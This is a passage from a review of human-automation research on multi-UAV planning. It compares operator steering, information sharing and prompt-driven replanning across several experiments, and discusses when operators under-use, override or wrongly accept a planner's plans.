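An operator's constraint can never improve the best possible route, as measured by the planner's own score, and may make it worse. Steering therefore helps only if the planner was failing to find that route, or if its score leaves out something that matters to the mission. For example, the operator may have seen where a target went, or may prefer losing a drone to leaving a patient without medicine.

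### Helping a planner to search

*Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning* (Lin and Goodrich, 2015) compared steering the planner with both planning by hand and leaving the planner alone. The operator apparently had no information that the planner lacked. Each of 26 students planned a 60-minute flight for one UAV searching for a missing person. A map showed how likely the person was to be at each place, and the aim was to fly over as much of that probability as possible. The second of two scenarios came from a real search for an elderly couple in a Virginia state park. It added a map of the vegetation, because the camera would detect someone on open ground every time but someone under dense cover only one time in three.

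The students had five minutes to plan each flight and used three methods in each scenario. In the manual method, they flew the UAV with the arrow keys at 30 times normal speed, and the program saved the path. In the pattern method, they joined spirals, back-and-forth sweeps and straight lines. In the method that Lin and Goodrich call sliding autonomy, they marked an endpoint on the map and moved a slider to set how many minutes the UAV should take to get there. The planner redrew the path as the slider moved. After approving a path, the student planned the next segment from its end, until the full hour of flight was planned.

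The endpoint is a subgoal, and the slider sets how long the planner can take to reach it. If the endpoint is six minutes away in a straight line and the slider is at 20 minutes, the planner has 14 extra minutes to use wherever it can collect the most probability. At 8 minutes, it has only two extra minutes, so the path is nearly straight. A student could also set no endpoint and give the planner the whole hour.

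Meanwhile, for the secondary task, messages appeared in a chat window about every three seconds, and every fifth one contained a simple question for the student.

| | Manual | Patterns | Sliding autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score (100 = best path any student found in that scenario) | 59.4 | 72.8 | 94.6 |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 61.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Chat questions missed | 53% | 57% | 55% |
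| Time spent planning | 243 s | 240 s | 228 s |

Steering produced much better paths than either way of planning by hand. Missed questions and planning time did not differ significantly, so the only sign that steering was easier is its lower workload rating compared with the manual method. Lin and Goodrich suggest that the students became absorbed in problem-solving while steering, whereas flying with the keys kept their hands busy but needed less thought.

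The manual method was a weak comparison, though, because students found the keys too sensitive, couldn't undo a mistake, and lost two of their five minutes if they started again. Placing waypoints at leisure would probably have given better paths. The pattern method is a fairer test of planning by hand, and steering still did 22 points better.

The planner alone scored 96.1 in the first scenario and 78.3 in the second. Of the 26 students, 23 beat that score when steering the planner in the first scenario, and 24 did in the second. The 94.6 in the table is an average over both scenarios. The students' average was above the planner's score in the first scenario and the maximum score is 100, so steering must have added less than 4 points on average there and between 11 and 15 in the second.

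The planner is designed to maximise this score, so by the inequality above, it can't have been finding the best paths. Lin and Goodrich chose this planner because it was fast enough to respond to the slider. They also tried a slower evolutionary algorithm, which takes the paths of several fast planners and keeps improving them. Without human help, the evolutionary algorithm scored slightly below the students' average in the first scenario and 5.4 points above it in the second, where only 7 students scored higher. A better planner could therefore have replaced much of the students' contribution.

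The fast planner needed very little steering to find a good path. With only one endpoint set, its best path in three attempts scored 99.5 in the first scenario and 98.6 in the second. Only 2 students beat this in the first scenario and 4 in the second, although most students set more endpoints. Lin and Goodrich apparently chose the single endpoint themselves, and they knew the planner well, so the result doesn't show how often a newcomer would find an endpoint that good.

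Most students (69%) nevertheless preferred the pattern method. Sliding autonomy had no undo button, and its paths often surprised them. A student might put the endpoint in one region and get a path that spent most of the flight in another, because that path scored higher. The only way to force the UAV towards the endpoint was then to shorten the time on the slider. Lin and Goodrich describe planning in such cases as a fight. But some students were glad to see a better path they hadn't considered.

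This task is very different from supervising several UAVs in flight. An operator can reasonably spend 228 seconds on one path before an hour-long flight, but not when one drone is about to enter closed airspace and three others also need attention.

### Guiding vehicles that bid for tasks

OPS-USERS, a testbed developed at MIT and Aurora Flight Sciences, gives one operator four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing UAV, a fixed-wing UAV, an unmanned boat and an armed UAV. The mission is to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Cummings, How and colleagues report in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that operators who guided the planner found up to 50% more targets than the planner did without guidance.

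The planner is decentralised. The vehicles divide up the tasks by auction, without a central computer to assign them. Each vehicle bids the amount a task would add to the score of its own plan. If searching a bay would add 8 points to the boat's plan and 5 to the fixed-wing UAV's, the boat gets the task. The vehicles exchange bids until no task belongs to two of them, which takes less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks.

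The operator decides what the vehicles should do, but not which vehicle does each task. The operator's decisions include classifying targets as hostile, friendly or unknown, setting priorities, adding places to search and approving weapon launches. The operator must also approve each new plan before the vehicles carry it out. A comparison screen shows the current plan next to the proposed one. The operator can try to add a missing task by dragging it into the plan, and the planner rejects the task if the vehicles don't have time for it.

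When a vehicle has time to spare, it searches for new targets. It computes its search path only four waypoints ahead, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. With four choices at each waypoint, there would be 256 possible paths of four waypoints and more than a million paths of ten.

The operator can help compensate for this limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each nearby waypoint yields 0.02 new targets on average, and each waypoint in a distant corner, ten waypoints away, yields 0.10. Over the next 20 waypoints, a vehicle that stays nearby finds 0.4 targets on average, while one that heads for the corner finds 10 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.2. A planner that computes only four waypoints ahead won't send the vehicle there, because it doesn't count targets that far away. The operator can see the unsearched corner on the map and add it as a task.

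Cummings and colleagues had each operator complete three 10-minute sessions, in which the system offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. For the planner-only baseline, one person ran 27 sessions, accepting every plan and never adding a place to search. The experiment had no manual baseline, so it can't show how the same operators would have done if they had assigned the vehicles themselves.

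The 50% improvement in targets found was the largest, but operators who guided the planner found at least 20% more targets at every replanning interval. They also searched up to 30% more of the area when new plans came every 30 or 45 seconds. At 120 seconds, the area searched did not differ significantly. Vehicles search when they have no other task, and longer gaps between plans delayed other tasks, which left more time for searching even with the obedient operator.

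Guidance made no detectable difference to tracking targets or destroying hostile ones. The planner already tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and operators could influence tracking only indirectly. Once the operator had declared a target hostile, the armed UAV followed it automatically until the order to fire. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people helped most with the search and were of little use in the rapid calculation that tracking requires.

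The 50% gain comes from only 9 of the 31 participants, those who checked new plans when prompted, so it isn't the average benefit of having an operator. (The next section covers why the others ignored the prompts.) The researchers grouped participants by this behaviour, not by their scores, but the 9 also performed significantly better than the other 22. If those 22 had found no more targets than the planner alone, the average gain across all 31 would be about 15%.

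These 9 operators changed about 30% of the planner's proposals and were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which performance tends to suffer. They could change plans and add search tasks, while the obedient operator did neither, so the experiment can't show which kind of guidance led to the extra targets being found.

### Reporting what the planner can't sense

In *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021), the operator mainly contributed information. A simulated drone had to catch a target that could drive along roads or escape across country. On a road, the target averaged 20 metres per second, against the drone's 15, so the drone couldn't simply chase it. The operator could see through seven cameras spread across the landscape, as well as the drone's own.

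The planner treats the search as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the situation is uncertain. It keeps a probability for each place the target might be, updates it after every observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result. An action can be a flight to a nearby road junction or a question to the operator, such as whether the target is north of the farm.

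Operators could also add places to the planner's vocabulary by outlining and naming them on the map. After labeling an area "pond", for instance, they could report whether the target was near it. They never drew a route. Each of the 36 participants did three trials of up to 15 minutes. They answered the planner's questions in one, volunteered reports in another, and did both in a third.

| Human input | Captures | Capture rate |
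| --- | --- | --- |
| None (planner only) | 19 of 40 runs | 47.5% |
| Answers to questions | 28 of 36 | 77.8% |
| Volunteered reports | 32 of 36 | 88.9% |
| Both | 35 of 36 | 97.2% |

(The published table gives 45.5% for the planner alone, but the text gives 47.5%, and only the second figure is possible with 40 runs.)

All three kinds of input raised the capture rate significantly above the planner-only baseline. The need for both is less certain, because doing both led to only three more captures than volunteering reports alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workload ratings were similar in all three trials. The drone caught the target slightly sooner with human help, but the difference wasn't significant, and the averages exclude runs in which the target escaped.

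Tests with simulated operators provide better evidence of why the help worked. Before testing people, Burks and colleagues wrote a program that drew sketches and answered questions with a chosen accuracy. In a simplified version of the task, a simulated operator with 90% accuracy raised the capture rate from 63% to 82%. One with 50% accuracy produced no significant improvement, and with one that drew no sketches, the drone did no better than it did alone.

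Bayes' rule explains why accuracy matters so much. Suppose the planner gives a 50% probability that the target is north of the farm, and the operator says yes. If operators are right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, the new probability is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If an operator is right only half the time, their answer is worthless because it leaves the probability at 0.5. An operator who is right 30% of the time is more useful, provided the planner accounts for how often they are wrong, because a "yes" then lowers the probability to 0.3.

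The relation between accuracy and capture time was weaker with real operators. People with higher average accuracy tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only 11% of the variation in their average capture times. Some reports that were wrong in detail still sent the drone in a useful direction.

HARPS offered no direct way to tell the drone where to go, so one participant deliberately gave false reports to get it away from a town it kept returning to. A true report that the target wasn't in the town would have worked just as well. According to Burks and colleagues, participants who did badly had often tried to send the drone to places they chose instead of helping it locate the target.

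More input could also slow the planner down, because each new sketch adds possible questions and therefore more actions to evaluate. Three of the four trials with the most sketches (14, 13 and 11) ended without a capture, and the drone repeated routes it had already flown. Across all the trials, however, the number of sketches had no clear relation to success.

### Reassigning drones that drop out

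HARPS had no manual baseline. Someone with seven cameras and a way to place waypoints might also have caught the target, perhaps less often and with more work. *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, by Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, did include a manual condition, but for task allocation rather than path planning.

Forty participants worked in pairs to find 20 hidden targets with six simulated UAVs. One person made the plans and the other watched the camera feeds. In both conditions, the pair decided where to search by marking points and regions on a map, using hints about where targets might be. In the manual condition, the planning operator also chose a UAV for each task. In the mixed-initiative condition, an algorithm called max-sum proposed the assignments and the operator could change them.

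If max-sum sends drone A to point X, B to Y and C to Z, the operator can require A to go to Y instead. The algorithm then removes A's other options and divides the remaining points between B and C. Likewise, if a drone is lost, the algorithm removes it from the problem and computes a new assignment, which the operator checks before the remaining drones carry it out.

In each condition, each pair flew two missions of up to ten minutes, one with all six drones and one in which three dropped out at unexpected times.

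The max-sum algorithm saved the planning operators effort. When drones dropped out, they made 32 fewer mouse clicks on average with it than without it. They also assigned about 5 drones per mission by hand instead of 25. The number of targets the pairs found didn't differ significantly between the conditions, with or without drop-outs.

The number of completed tasks is harder to interpret. After drop-outs, pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the algorithm and 2.6 by hand, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The difference was significant for point tasks alone. With the algorithm, the number of tasks varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 8.1), so a few very active pairs could account for much of the higher average.

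Workload depended on whether anything went wrong:

| | Manual | Mixed-initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six drones available | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Three drones dropped out | 31.0 | 29.9 |

The interaction was significant, meaning that max-sum's effect on workload differed between the two situations. Most of that difference comes from the first row, where the algorithm added 6 points. When drones dropped out, it reduced workload by only 1 point. Operators checked its assignments and sometimes disagreed with them, which was extra work when there was no emergency to justify it.

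The number of targets found was lower in missions with drop-outs, but fatigue may explain part of the difference. The mission with drop-outs always came straight after the one without them in the same condition, and performance fell as the session went on. The comparison of allocation methods is more reliable because the order of the manual and mixed-initiative conditions varied between pairs.

There was no planner-only baseline, and max-sum couldn't have done the mission alone because people had to choose where to search. That may be why max-sum didn't affect the number of targets found. In both conditions, success depended on the pairs sending drones to the right places and spotting targets on camera themselves. Participants also noticed that max-sum ignored which areas they had already explored. Some sent two drones to an important area so that one could continue if the other dropped out.

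### Choosing which constraint to break

Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied delivery routes instead of searches. Several drones leave a depot with packages, and if one fails or new customers appear, someone has to change the routes mid-flight. The operators did this by hand, using a display that showed each drone's remaining range, load and expected return time.

*Human Control Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* (Klein Koerkamp, 2017) compared 16 people using this display with an optimisation algorithm. People sometimes found a workable plan faster and more reliably than the optimiser, but their plans were generally less efficient. The study compared planning by hand with leaving the job to the planner, and had no condition in which people steered the optimiser.

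The results suggest a way for the operator and the algorithm to work together. Klein Koerkamp, Borst and colleagues propose in *Supporting Humans in Solving Multi-UAV Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* that the operator quickly supply a safe, workable plan from which the algorithm can look for the best one. Suppose a drone fails and another has to take over its deliveries within 30 seconds. If the operator finds a workable route in 20 seconds and the optimiser needs a minute to find a shorter one, the drone can set off on the operator's route and switch later. This works only if the drone still has enough battery to switch to the shorter route by then.

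*Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* (Gupta, Borst and Mulder, 2022) describes a later experiment in which 16 students and staff members had to reroute drones when at least one was low on battery. The problems had no complete solution, so participants could serve every customer only by losing a drone. An optimiser, run beforehand as a check, had found no plan that met all the constraints.

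The experimenters told participants before each five-minute scenario whether the drones were carrying medical supplies or coffee beans. With medical supplies, participants tried to serve as many customers as possible, even if it meant that a drone ran out of battery or too many arrived at the depot at once. With coffee, they prioritized getting the drones home and left more packages undelivered. Some participants who sacrificed a drone arranged for it to come down on the last leg of its route, near the depot, where it would be easier to recover.

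Participants rated their workload higher when delivering medical supplies than when delivering coffee, but made fewer mouse clicks. According to Gupta and colleagues, they clicked less because they accepted a plan that was good enough for the medical supplies, whereas they kept adjusting the coffee routes to improve them.

Gupta and colleagues' experiment had neither a steering condition nor a fair planner-only baseline. People could break a constraint and the optimiser couldn't, so its failure to find a solution doesn't show how well it would have done under the same rules. As a next step, they suggest that the operator adjust the mission's objective and constraints and leave the routing to an algorithm. The experiment does show that the same map and drones can require different plans depending on what is in the packages, which the optimiser's score did not take into account.

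### Extra information or a better control mode?

When an operator improves on a planner, the improvement can come from what the operator knows or from how the two work together. To separate these, imagine a planner that receives everything the operator knows automatically, with no further help. Then

total improvement = (informed planner − planner alone) + (steered planner − informed planner)

The first bracket is the value of the information. The second is the value of steering when both sides have the same information, and it can be negative if the operator's constraints hinder the planner.

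| Experiment | Manual baseline | Planner-only baseline | What the operator had that the planner lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and Goodrich | Yes | Yes | Apparently nothing |
| Cummings and colleagues | No | Yes, with an obedient operator | A view of the map beyond the planner's next four waypoints |
| Burks and colleagues | No | Yes | Seven camera views |
| Ramchurn and colleagues | Yes | No | Hints about targets and the pair's own priorities |
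| Klein Koerkamp | Yes, but no steering | Yes | Probably nothing, but a quick eye for workable routes |
| Gupta and colleagues | By hand only | No | The purpose of the delivery |

In HARPS, nearly all of the increase in success rate from 47.5% to 97.2% came from the information operators gave the planner. They couldn't constrain its route, so a planner that could recognise the target on the seven cameras would have had much the same information without them. The experiment is good evidence for connecting people who can see the target to a planner that can't, but poor evidence that subgoals or optional use of a planner would double the success rate.

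Lin and Goodrich's students improved the paths without adding any new information, by splitting a long flight into parts that a fast planner could handle well. Their improvement over the planner was much smaller than in HARPS, at least in the easier scenario, and the slower algorithm achieved most of it without a person. The experiments measure different things, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason for caution about attributing a large improvement to the control mode alone.

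OPS-USERS is a mixed case. The operators seem to have had little information about undiscovered targets that the system lacked, and their main advantage was that they could consider the whole map. This suggests that the case belongs in the second bracket. But the operators may also have noticed patterns in where targets appeared, and the experiment could not measure this.

A manual baseline tests whether operators with the same information do better with the planner or without it. In Ramchurn and colleagues' study, pairs had the same hints and cameras in both conditions and found about as many targets with the planner as without it. The students in Lin and Goodrich's study did far better with the planner. The results may differ because Lin and Goodrich's planner worked out a long, detailed path that people drew badly by hand, whereas max-sum, used in Ramchurn and colleagues' study, matched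 at most six drones to a handful of tasks, which people could already manage.

HARPS could separate the planner's effect from the cameras' in its own task by adding a group of participants who have the same seven cameras but place the drone's waypoints themselves. If they also caught the target in nearly every trial, the cameras would explain the improvement, and the planner would be useful only if it saved work. If they caught it much less often, the improvement would also depend on the planner's calculations, because an operator can know where a faster target is without knowing where to intercept it.

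## Why do operators ignore or override a planner that could help them?

In the OPS-USERS experiment, the largest gain from guiding the planner came from the 9 of 31 operators who checked new plans when the system prompted them. The other 22 had the same planner and four vehicles. An operator can ignore a prompt and still use the planner constantly, so these 22 did not necessarily ignore the planner itself.

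### What ignoring a prompt means

Cummings, Clare and Hart studied these prompts in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), apparently in the same experiment. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, a button turned green and a sound alerted the operator that the planner had a schedule it scored above the current one. Pressing the button opened the comparison screen, where the operator could accept the new schedule, reject it or try to modify it. The planner could have produced new schedules every few seconds, but the experimenters held them back to control how much work the prompts created.

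Shorter intervals between prompts kept operators busier, and at high prompting rates the whole system performed worse. The experimenters set the intervals, so this is good evidence that frequent prompts can do harm. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports that, in surveys after each session, about 35% of participants were frustrated by the planner. The survey figure doesn't show whether the frustrated operators were the ones who ignored the prompts.

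Operators who followed the prompts performed significantly better and had less workload than those who ignored them. Cummings, Clare and Hart call following the prompts "consensus", meaning agreement about when to look at a new plan, so an operator who opened every plan on time and rejected them all would still have followed the prompts.

At least a third of the operators ignored the preset intervals. If this is the experiment with 31 participants, 9 followed the prompts, at least 11 ignored them, and at most 11 were in between.

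Some operators looked at new plans less often than the system suggested. Others looked more often, which they could do because the button also worked between prompts, and operators generally couldn't wait the full 120 seconds. Cummings and colleagues' conclusion is about operators who ignored the prompts and also imposed rapid replans of their own. Those operators consulted the planner too much, so it is wrong to call their problem "under-use".

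Operators needed the planner because they couldn't assign tasks to vehicles themselves. If they ignored a prompt, the last approved plan kept running, and the vehicles could still swap tasks among themselves without approval. Missing one prompt therefore had limited consequences, especially when another was due in 30 seconds.

### Does following the prompts improve results?

Participants decided for themselves whether to follow the prompts, so the difference between followers and ignorers doesn't show that following helps. Skill could explain it. Take 10 skilled operators who each find 12 targets and 10 less skilled ones who each find 8, whatever they do about the prompts. If 8 of the skilled operators follow the prompts and only 2 of the others do, the averages are

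followers: (8 × 12 + 2 × 8) / 10 = 11.2 targets

ignorers: (2 × 12 + 8 × 8) / 10 = 8.8 targets

The followers find 27% more targets, although following the prompts makes no difference to anyone.

In the 2010 study, participants with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner and performed better. Cummings and colleagues attribute the better performance to the collaboration, but people used to games may also be quicker at reading a busy map and switching between tasks. Participants who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes to UAVs in general, which they may have held beforehand or formed during a bad session.

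Overload is another possible common cause, since an operator who is behind on identifying targets may miss both the next prompt and the next target. Poor results could also come first and lead to the extra replanning. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) built a computer model of a feedback loop in which operators who see the mission going badly intervene more often, which raises their workload until their interventions do less good. In one simulation, that point came when operators were busy about 80% of the time. Clare built the harmful effect of overload into the model, so the simulation illustrates how the loop could work but can't show that it caused the 2010 results.

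Random assignment would separate these explanations. Experimenters could instruct a randomly chosen half of the participants to open every new plan at the prompt, and let the other half open plans whenever they liked. Both halves would then contain about the same mix of skill, gaming experience and attitudes. Not everyone would obey, so the analysis should compare the two halves as assigned:

effect of following = difference in results / difference in the share who follow

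If the instruction raised the share of followers from 30% to 80% and the average rose by 1 target, following the prompts would add an average of 1 / 0.5 = 2 targets for the people whose behaviour the instruction changed. This assumes that the instruction affects results only by making people follow the prompts. Another version of the experiment would lock the comparison screen between prompts in a random half of the sessions, to test whether operators' own rapid replans lower performance.

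Clare's thesis also contains evidence against a simple link between consensus and good results. It analyses 60 missions of 20 minutes each from another OPS-USERS experiment, in which the system prompted operators whenever the planner had a better plan. The high performers were significantly less satisfied with the planner than the low performers and intervened significantly more often. They also spent much less time on each replan, and their busy time was no higher. This comparison has the same weakness as the one from 2010, since skilled people may notice more faults in a plan and fix them faster. But its result is the opposite, so the followers' better results in 2010 can't be taken as a general rule.

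A later experiment in the thesis also complicates the finding about gamers. Frequent players were more prone to trust the planner too much, and those primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more, which suggests that these players did not need to agree with the planner more.

### What happened when operators could set the interval

If a fixed interval suits some people badly, one obvious remedy is to let them choose their own. Clare, Maere and Cummings added a dial to the map screen that let operators set the prompting interval anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Their 29 participants were 18 to 31 years old, and about a third had military experience. All had already used the testbed without the dial, 16 in an earlier experiment and 13 in a practice session just beforehand. Each flew three 15-minute missions, with the dial initially set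 to 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The order of these settings varied between participants.

Operators moved the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62%. Only two people never touched it.

| Starting interval | Never moved the dial | Average interval during the mission (mean / median) | Final interval (mean / median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 s | 12 of 29 | 65 s / 30 s | 71 s / 30 s |
| 45 s | 13 of 29 | 70 s / 45 s | 81 s / 45 s |
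| 120 s | 8 of 29 | 102 s / 93 s | 94 s / 68.5 s |

(These figures leave out people who turned the prompts off: the final intervals exclude those who ended that way, and the averages exclude anyone who did so at any point.)

The means and medians differ because many operators kept their starting interval while a few chose very long ones. For example, five people who finish at 30, 30, 30, 60 and 200 seconds have a median of 30 and a mean of 70. The dial's range adds to the difference, since someone who starts at 30 seconds can shorten the interval by at most 29 seconds but lengthen it by up to 330.

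A median of exactly 30 seconds doesn't mean that most operators were content with that setting. Two operators finished that mission with the prompts off, which leaves 27. Twelve of these had never moved the dial from 30, so the median stays at 30 unless at least 14 of the other 15 finish on the same side, all above it or all below it.

Clare and colleagues conclude that the starting interval biased operators' choices towards it, which they call a framing effect. The average interval during the mission overstates this effect because it weights each setting by how long it was used, including the time before the operator first changed it. In a 15-minute mission, an operator who starts at 30 seconds and switches to 120 after five minutes averages (5 × 30 + 10 × 120) / 15 = 90 seconds. An operator who starts at 120 and stays there averages 120 seconds, although both settled on the same interval.

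The final interval is a fairer measure, and the starting value had a weaker but still statistically significant effect on it (p = 0.041). The lowest and highest starting values were 90 seconds apart. By the end, the means were 22 seconds apart and the medians 38.5 seconds apart, about 24% and 43% of the original gap. Some of the remaining gap may be due to inertia, since an operator who never changes the setting may be too busy to think about it rather than satisfied with it.

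The starting value had no detectable effect on how often operators looked at new plans (p = 0.466). Operators apparently kept to their own pace regardless of the prompts. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an earlier account by Maere, Clare and Cummings of what seems to be the same experiment, emphasizes these personal preferences more than the influence of the starting value.

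Operators who set longer intervals tended to replan less often. Clare and colleagues describe the two as closely aligned, but the correlation was only 0.325, so the intervals people set explained only a small part of the variation in how often they replanned.

Performance depended on the starting interval between prompts. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the interval started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed more hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds than at any other starting value. The area searched didn't differ significantly. Frequent prompting at the start therefore went with worse results on some measures, but starting at 120 seconds wasn't best on all of them. According to Maere and colleagues, operators destroyed more targets in missions with more replanning but tracked them less well, so the best rate may depend on whether the commander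 cares more about destroying targets or tracking them.

It is hard to see how the starting value produced these differences. It didn't change how often operators replanned on average or their busy time, and the average prompting interval did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Frequent alerts in the first minutes could have disrupted the mission in a way these measures don't capture. Differences between the missions could also explain the results. Each operator flew three different scenarios, which Clare and colleagues describe as similar in difficulty. If each scenario was always paired with the same starting interval, a slightly harder layout of targets could have produced the whole effect.

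They also conclude that the dial let operators control their workload, because busy time no longer depended on the starting interval as it had when the intervals were fixed. This is plausible, but the experiment had no group without the dial, and the missions were longer than the earlier ones. With the 30-second start, 12 operators left the dial alone and kept getting frequent prompts. These operators may have controlled their workload by ignoring the prompts, which doesn't require a dial.

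### Why an operator might leave a plan unread or reject it

Checking a plan takes time that the operator needs for other work. Clare's thesis describes a further experiment in which 31 operators each flew two busy 10-minute missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds and one with prompts every 45 seconds. Operators were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission with the 30-second interval, but only briefly, near the start, with the 45-second interval. The extra work did not significantly improve performance.

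Other duties, such as identifying targets and answering messages, took about 45% of the time in these missions. When busy time was above 70%, comparing plans and creating search tasks must therefore have taken more than 25%, or 7.5 seconds in every 30. An operator this busy has a good reason to ignore some prompts. The system offers a new plan whenever its score is higher, and the operator can't tell how much higher without opening it.

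Interruption adds work beyond checking the plan, because an operator who stops to look at a schedule has to find their place again in the task they left. The experiments can't separate the effects of interruption and checking, since every shorter interval meant both more alerts and more plans to check. The dial study suggests that operators didn't want to eliminate interruptions, since only 4 of the 87 missions ended with the prompts off. On average, people who started at 120 seconds chose more frequent prompts, and Clare and colleagues suggest boredom as the reason.

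An experimenter could test how much interruptions hurt performance by delaying half the alerts until the operator had finished the current task. The number of plans to check would stay about the same, so any improvement would have to come from better timing.

Operators sometimes override the planner because they have information that it lacks. In OPS-USERS, intelligence arrived as text in a chat window, and the planner could propose outdated plans until the operator turned that intelligence into a new search task or target label. Cummings and colleagues note in their paper on decentralised control that the planner also did not account for uncertainty about the vehicles, including their health and capabilities. In a real mission, an operator who had seen a UAV's camera start to fail would be right to reject a plan that relied on that camera.

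Operators may also override a planner that has all the facts but weighs them differently than they do. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, note that planners typically score only the variables their designers chose at the start, with fixed weights. An operator who has just been ordered to protect a convoy may want to track one target continuously, while the planner's score still favours finding new ones. According to Clare's summary of earlier research, aligning the planner's goals with the operator's can raise situation awareness, confidence and spare mental capacity. If so, some operators who appear to distrust a planner disagree with its goals for the mission.

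Early, visible errors are a more speculative cause. A short mission leaves little time for trust to recover. For example, if an error puts an operator's trust 40 points below the level the planner's performance justifies, and the gap halves every three minutes, it is still 10 points after six minutes of a ten-minute mission. Clare's computer model includes a delay of this kind, and it matched the high performers best when their simulated trust adjusted fastest. But the data used for that fit contained no measurements of trust, so the delay was an assumption of the model.

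The experiments on prompting varied how often plans appeared but not when the planner made mistakes, so they don't show how an error affects later reliance. A direct test would give two groups the same ten plans, nine good and one plainly bad, with the bad plan second for one group and ninth for the other. If early errors cause under-use, the first group should open or accept fewer of the third through eighth plans, which are good for both groups. Experimenters would have to count extra requests as well as missed prompts, since operators with low trust may, as Clare notes, spend too much time replanning and adjusting the schedule.

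Confidence in their own skill can lead people to step in when they have little to add. The best recent evidence is the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Novices were more confident in their waypoints than intermediate participants were, but only the intermediates' waypoints made a significant difference. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to when to override the robot, at least among the 11 novices. It isn't clear that confidence also keeps people from looking at a planner's proposals. In the dial study, operators' confidence ratings did not correlate significantly with the intervals they chose.

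Experience can also justify an override. One of the pilots in Xu and colleagues' study distrusted the default routes and placed waypoints before take-off. Whether this was overconfidence or good foresight depends on how those routes would have performed.

### Telling under-use from justified rejection

Opening a plan and accepting it are separate decisions. Opening one is worthwhile if

p × G > C

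where p is the chance that the new plan is worth accepting, G is how much such a plan would improve the mission, and C is what the mission loses while the operator looks. With a 20% chance of gaining 3 points and a cost of 1 point, looking gains 0.6 points on average and costs 1. An operator who skips such prompts is using the planner sensibly, even though one plan in five would have helped.

Once the operator has opened a proposed plan, the time spent looking at it can't be recovered, so the decision should depend only on whether it is better than the current plan. The rejection rate doesn't measure how well the operator judges this. Suppose 70 of 100 proposed plans are better than the current plan and 30 are worse. One operator rejects the 30 worse plans. Another rejects 30 at random, which on average means rejecting 21 better plans and accepting 21 worse ones. Both have a rejection rate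 of 30%, but the second operator both under-uses the planner and over-relies on it.

To tell these two operators apart, researchers need to know what would have happened under the plan the operator rejected. In a simulator, they could save the mission's state at each decision, then run it forward many times with both the old and new plans, moving the hidden targets differently in each run. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they continued their simulation from each participant's waypoint. The average over many runs matters more than the outcome of the actual mission, because a sensible rejection can turn out badly by chance.

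The comparison also has to include what the operator knew at the time. If a chat message has reported a target's location and the planner hasn't received it, the reruns should put the target at the location given in the message, with some allowance for the message being wrong. Otherwise they would repeat the planner's mistake and count a well-informed rejection as under-use. Scoring the reruns with the planner's fixed weights would also be unfair to the operator, because every disagreement about priorities would count as an operator error.

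Finally, researchers need to know whether the operator chose to skip a prompt or didn't notice it, because a log of button presses looks the same in both cases. Eye tracking would help to distinguish them, and so would a "not now" button that takes a fraction of a second to press. An operator who didn't notice the prompt needs a better alert, whereas one who pressed "not now" may need fewer prompts, or prompts that show how much better the new plan would be.

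## When do operators accept a planner's bad plan?

Operators can approve a bad plan without checking it properly, or follow a recommendation that solves one problem and creates another. They could also accept a bad plan without seeing it, if the system put new plans into effect whenever an operator ignored a prompt. In OPS-USERS, the old plan kept running when an operator ignored a prompt.

### What happens if the operator doesn't answer

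Under management by consent, a plan takes effect only if the operator approves it, while under management by exception it takes effect unless the operator rejects it. Suppose the planner proposes a new route for drone 2 that saves a minute but passes over a crowd that the planner has no information about. When the proposal appears, the operator is drawing a detour for drone 3. The operator needs another 12 seconds to finish the detour and then 6 seconds to look at the new route and notice the crowd, for a total of 18 seconds.

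| Time since the proposal | Management by consent | Management by exception, with a 15-second veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Drone 2 stays on its old route | Drone 2 stays on its old route and a countdown starts |
| 12 s | The operator finishes with drone 3 and opens the proposal | The operator finishes with drone 3 and opens the proposal |
| 15 s | Nothing changes | Drone 2 turns onto the new route |
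| 18 s | The operator rejects the new route | The operator notices the crowd and has to turn drone 2 back |

In both columns, the operator does the same things and reaches the right decision at the same time, but under management by exception that decision comes three seconds too late.

When the planner's proposal is good, requiring the operator's consent can be the more dangerous rule. For example, if drone 2's old route enters closed airspace after 16 seconds and the new route avoids it, a drone that waits for approval will already be in the closed airspace when the operator approves the new route.

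A simple formula shows how often the veto would come in time. Let the veto window last W seconds, let checking the route take C seconds, and let the operator's other task last L seconds in total. If the proposal appears at a random moment during that task, and the operator always finishes the task first, then

chance of a timely veto = (W − C) / L

as long as W − C is no longer than the task. With a 15-second window, 6 seconds of checking and a 40-second task, the chance is 9/40, or about 23%. A 30-second window raises it to 24/40, or 60%, but also delays every good change by another 15 seconds.

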